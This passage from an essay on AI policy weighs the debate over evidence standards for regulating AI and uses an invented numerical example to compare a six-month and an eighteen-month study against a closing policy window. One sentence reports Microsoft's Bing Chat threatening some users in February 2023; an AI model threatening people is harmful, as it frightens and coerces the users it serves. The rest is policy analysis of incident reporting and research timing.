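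Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of evidence can prevent governments from ever getting the evidence. Companies decide what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem without publishing a report that other researchers could learn from. Researchers also tend to study what they can measure easily, and laboratory tests reveal little about effects on a whole society. A record without accidents can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine flights before breaking apart on its tenth.

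Casper and colleagues add that much AI research comes from companies that regulation would affect, or from academics those companies have funded. They point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors, including a vice-president at Meta and several company founders, had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. In October 2024 the publishers added a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Casper and colleagues also quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and compare this with recent arguments against regulating AI.

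The undisclosed ties are a fair reason to read the 2024 article more carefully, but they don't refute it. The tobacco comparison, like the historical cases in the California Working Group's report, leaves out cases where the feared harm never happened.

The two sides are closer in practice than their papers' titles suggest. Casper and colleagues want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, and they list 15 objectives for such rules. The 2024 article also supported registration, incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no particular role in them. The Working Group, with Bommasani as a lead writer, went further in 2025 and recommended that California collect reports of serious incidents, which SB 53 now requires. Other members also continued to make the general argument. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*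 (2025) cites a follow-up article in *Science* whose 20 authors include all three leads of the Working Group.

The main disagreement is over strict measures, such as a power to block a model's release. For a researcher who expects more than one window, this suggests using the first to get companies to record the information a later decision will depend on. If a law passed this year requires developers to report how long they took to notice each accident, a team could have several years of data by the time legislators consider requiring monitoring. A researcher who thinks the next window is the last has much less reason to use it for data collection.

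### An illustration: six months or eighteen

The invented example below shows how much the choice between a fast study and a slow one can depend on the value of research finished after the window closes. A team wants to know how well AI companies detect accidents. It can survey the companies in six months or follow real cases for eighteen. A legislature has just taken up the subject, and each month there is an 8 percent chance that the window closes.

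The chance that the window is still open after *n* months is 0.92ⁿ, which is 0.61 after six months and 0.22 after eighteen. Half of such windows would close within a little over eight months.

Suppose that a late study keeps 40 percent of the value it would have had on time, because an agency or the next legislature can still use it. The team can then expect to keep this share of each study's value:

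- six months: 0.606 + 0.394 × 0.4 = 0.76
- eighteen months: 0.223 + 0.777 × 0.4 = 0.53

Dividing 0.76 by 0.53 gives about 1.4, so the longer study is the better choice only if, when delivered on time, it would be at least 1.4 times as useful as the survey. The table shows the same calculation under other assumptions about late research.

| Value a late study keeps | Expected share, 6 months | Expected share, 18 months | How much more useful the longer study must be |
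|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.22 | 2.7 times |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.30 | 2.1 times |
| 40% | 0.76 | 0.53 | 1.4 times |
| 70% | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.15 times |

The closing rate is the same in every row, so the choice depends on how much value a study keeps after missing its window. The lower rows fit Leicht's expectation of further windows. The rows near the top better fit Green-Lowe's fear that companies will soon be too powerful to regulate, which implies that he should prefer quick work or none. Two people who agree about the risks of AI and the quality of both studies could therefore still choose differently.

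### Where the illustration could mislead

The constant 8 percent monthly chance is the assumption most likely to be wrong, because once a bill exists, the legislature's calendar matters more. If the last day for amendments is ten months away and the window stays open until then, the survey will be on time and the longer study will be late. If a late study keeps 40 percent of its value, the longer study would have to be 2.5 times as useful as the survey to match it, and if it keeps 10 percent, ten times as useful. If the deadline is two years away, both will be on time, and the longer study is the better choice if it is even slightly more useful. A team should therefore look up the dates first and estimate probabilities only for what the calendar doesn't settle, such as whether the bill will reach a vote.

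Nobody has measured how much of a study's value survives after a policy window closes. The share was probably high in Brussels after December 2023, when a code, guidelines and standards still had to follow the AI Act. It looked close to zero after Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, until he commissioned a report and Senator Scott Wiener introduced a new bill. A team can make a rough estimate by asking who will still have decisions to make after the main one, and whether the issue has a sponsor who would try again.

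The two studies may also keep different shares of their value. A survey designed around the wording of one bill may be nearly worthless after the vote, while a careful account of why companies miss accidents could be useful for years. If the survey kept 10 percent of its value and the longer study 40 percent, the longer one would need to be only 1.2 times as useful. But with AI the longer study may lose more of its value, since eighteen months of work on a particular model may describe a system that nobody uses any more.

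The example assumes that the team starts when the window opens. If it had started the longer study a year earlier, only six months of work would remain, and the chance of finishing on time would rise from 0.22 to 0.61. This gain supports the advice to prepare before a crisis. The window may never open, but that risk is easier to accept if the study would be useful anyway.

Research also runs late, and if the six-month survey takes nine months, its chance of arriving in time drops from 0.61 to 0.47. Even if a study arrives in time, the large questions may be closed and only the exemptions still open. Both problems are reasons to publish in stages, as the California Working Group did with its draft report. A team could publish its first cases after six months and keep collecting more, though this would take some extra time and the early cases might turn out to be unusual.

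Finally, the example leaves out the possibility that a study does harm. A rushed finding can be wrong, and legislators may write it into a law that nobody revises. Researchers offered the threshold of 10^26 operations only as an example in 2023, and three years later it was in a bill before Congress.
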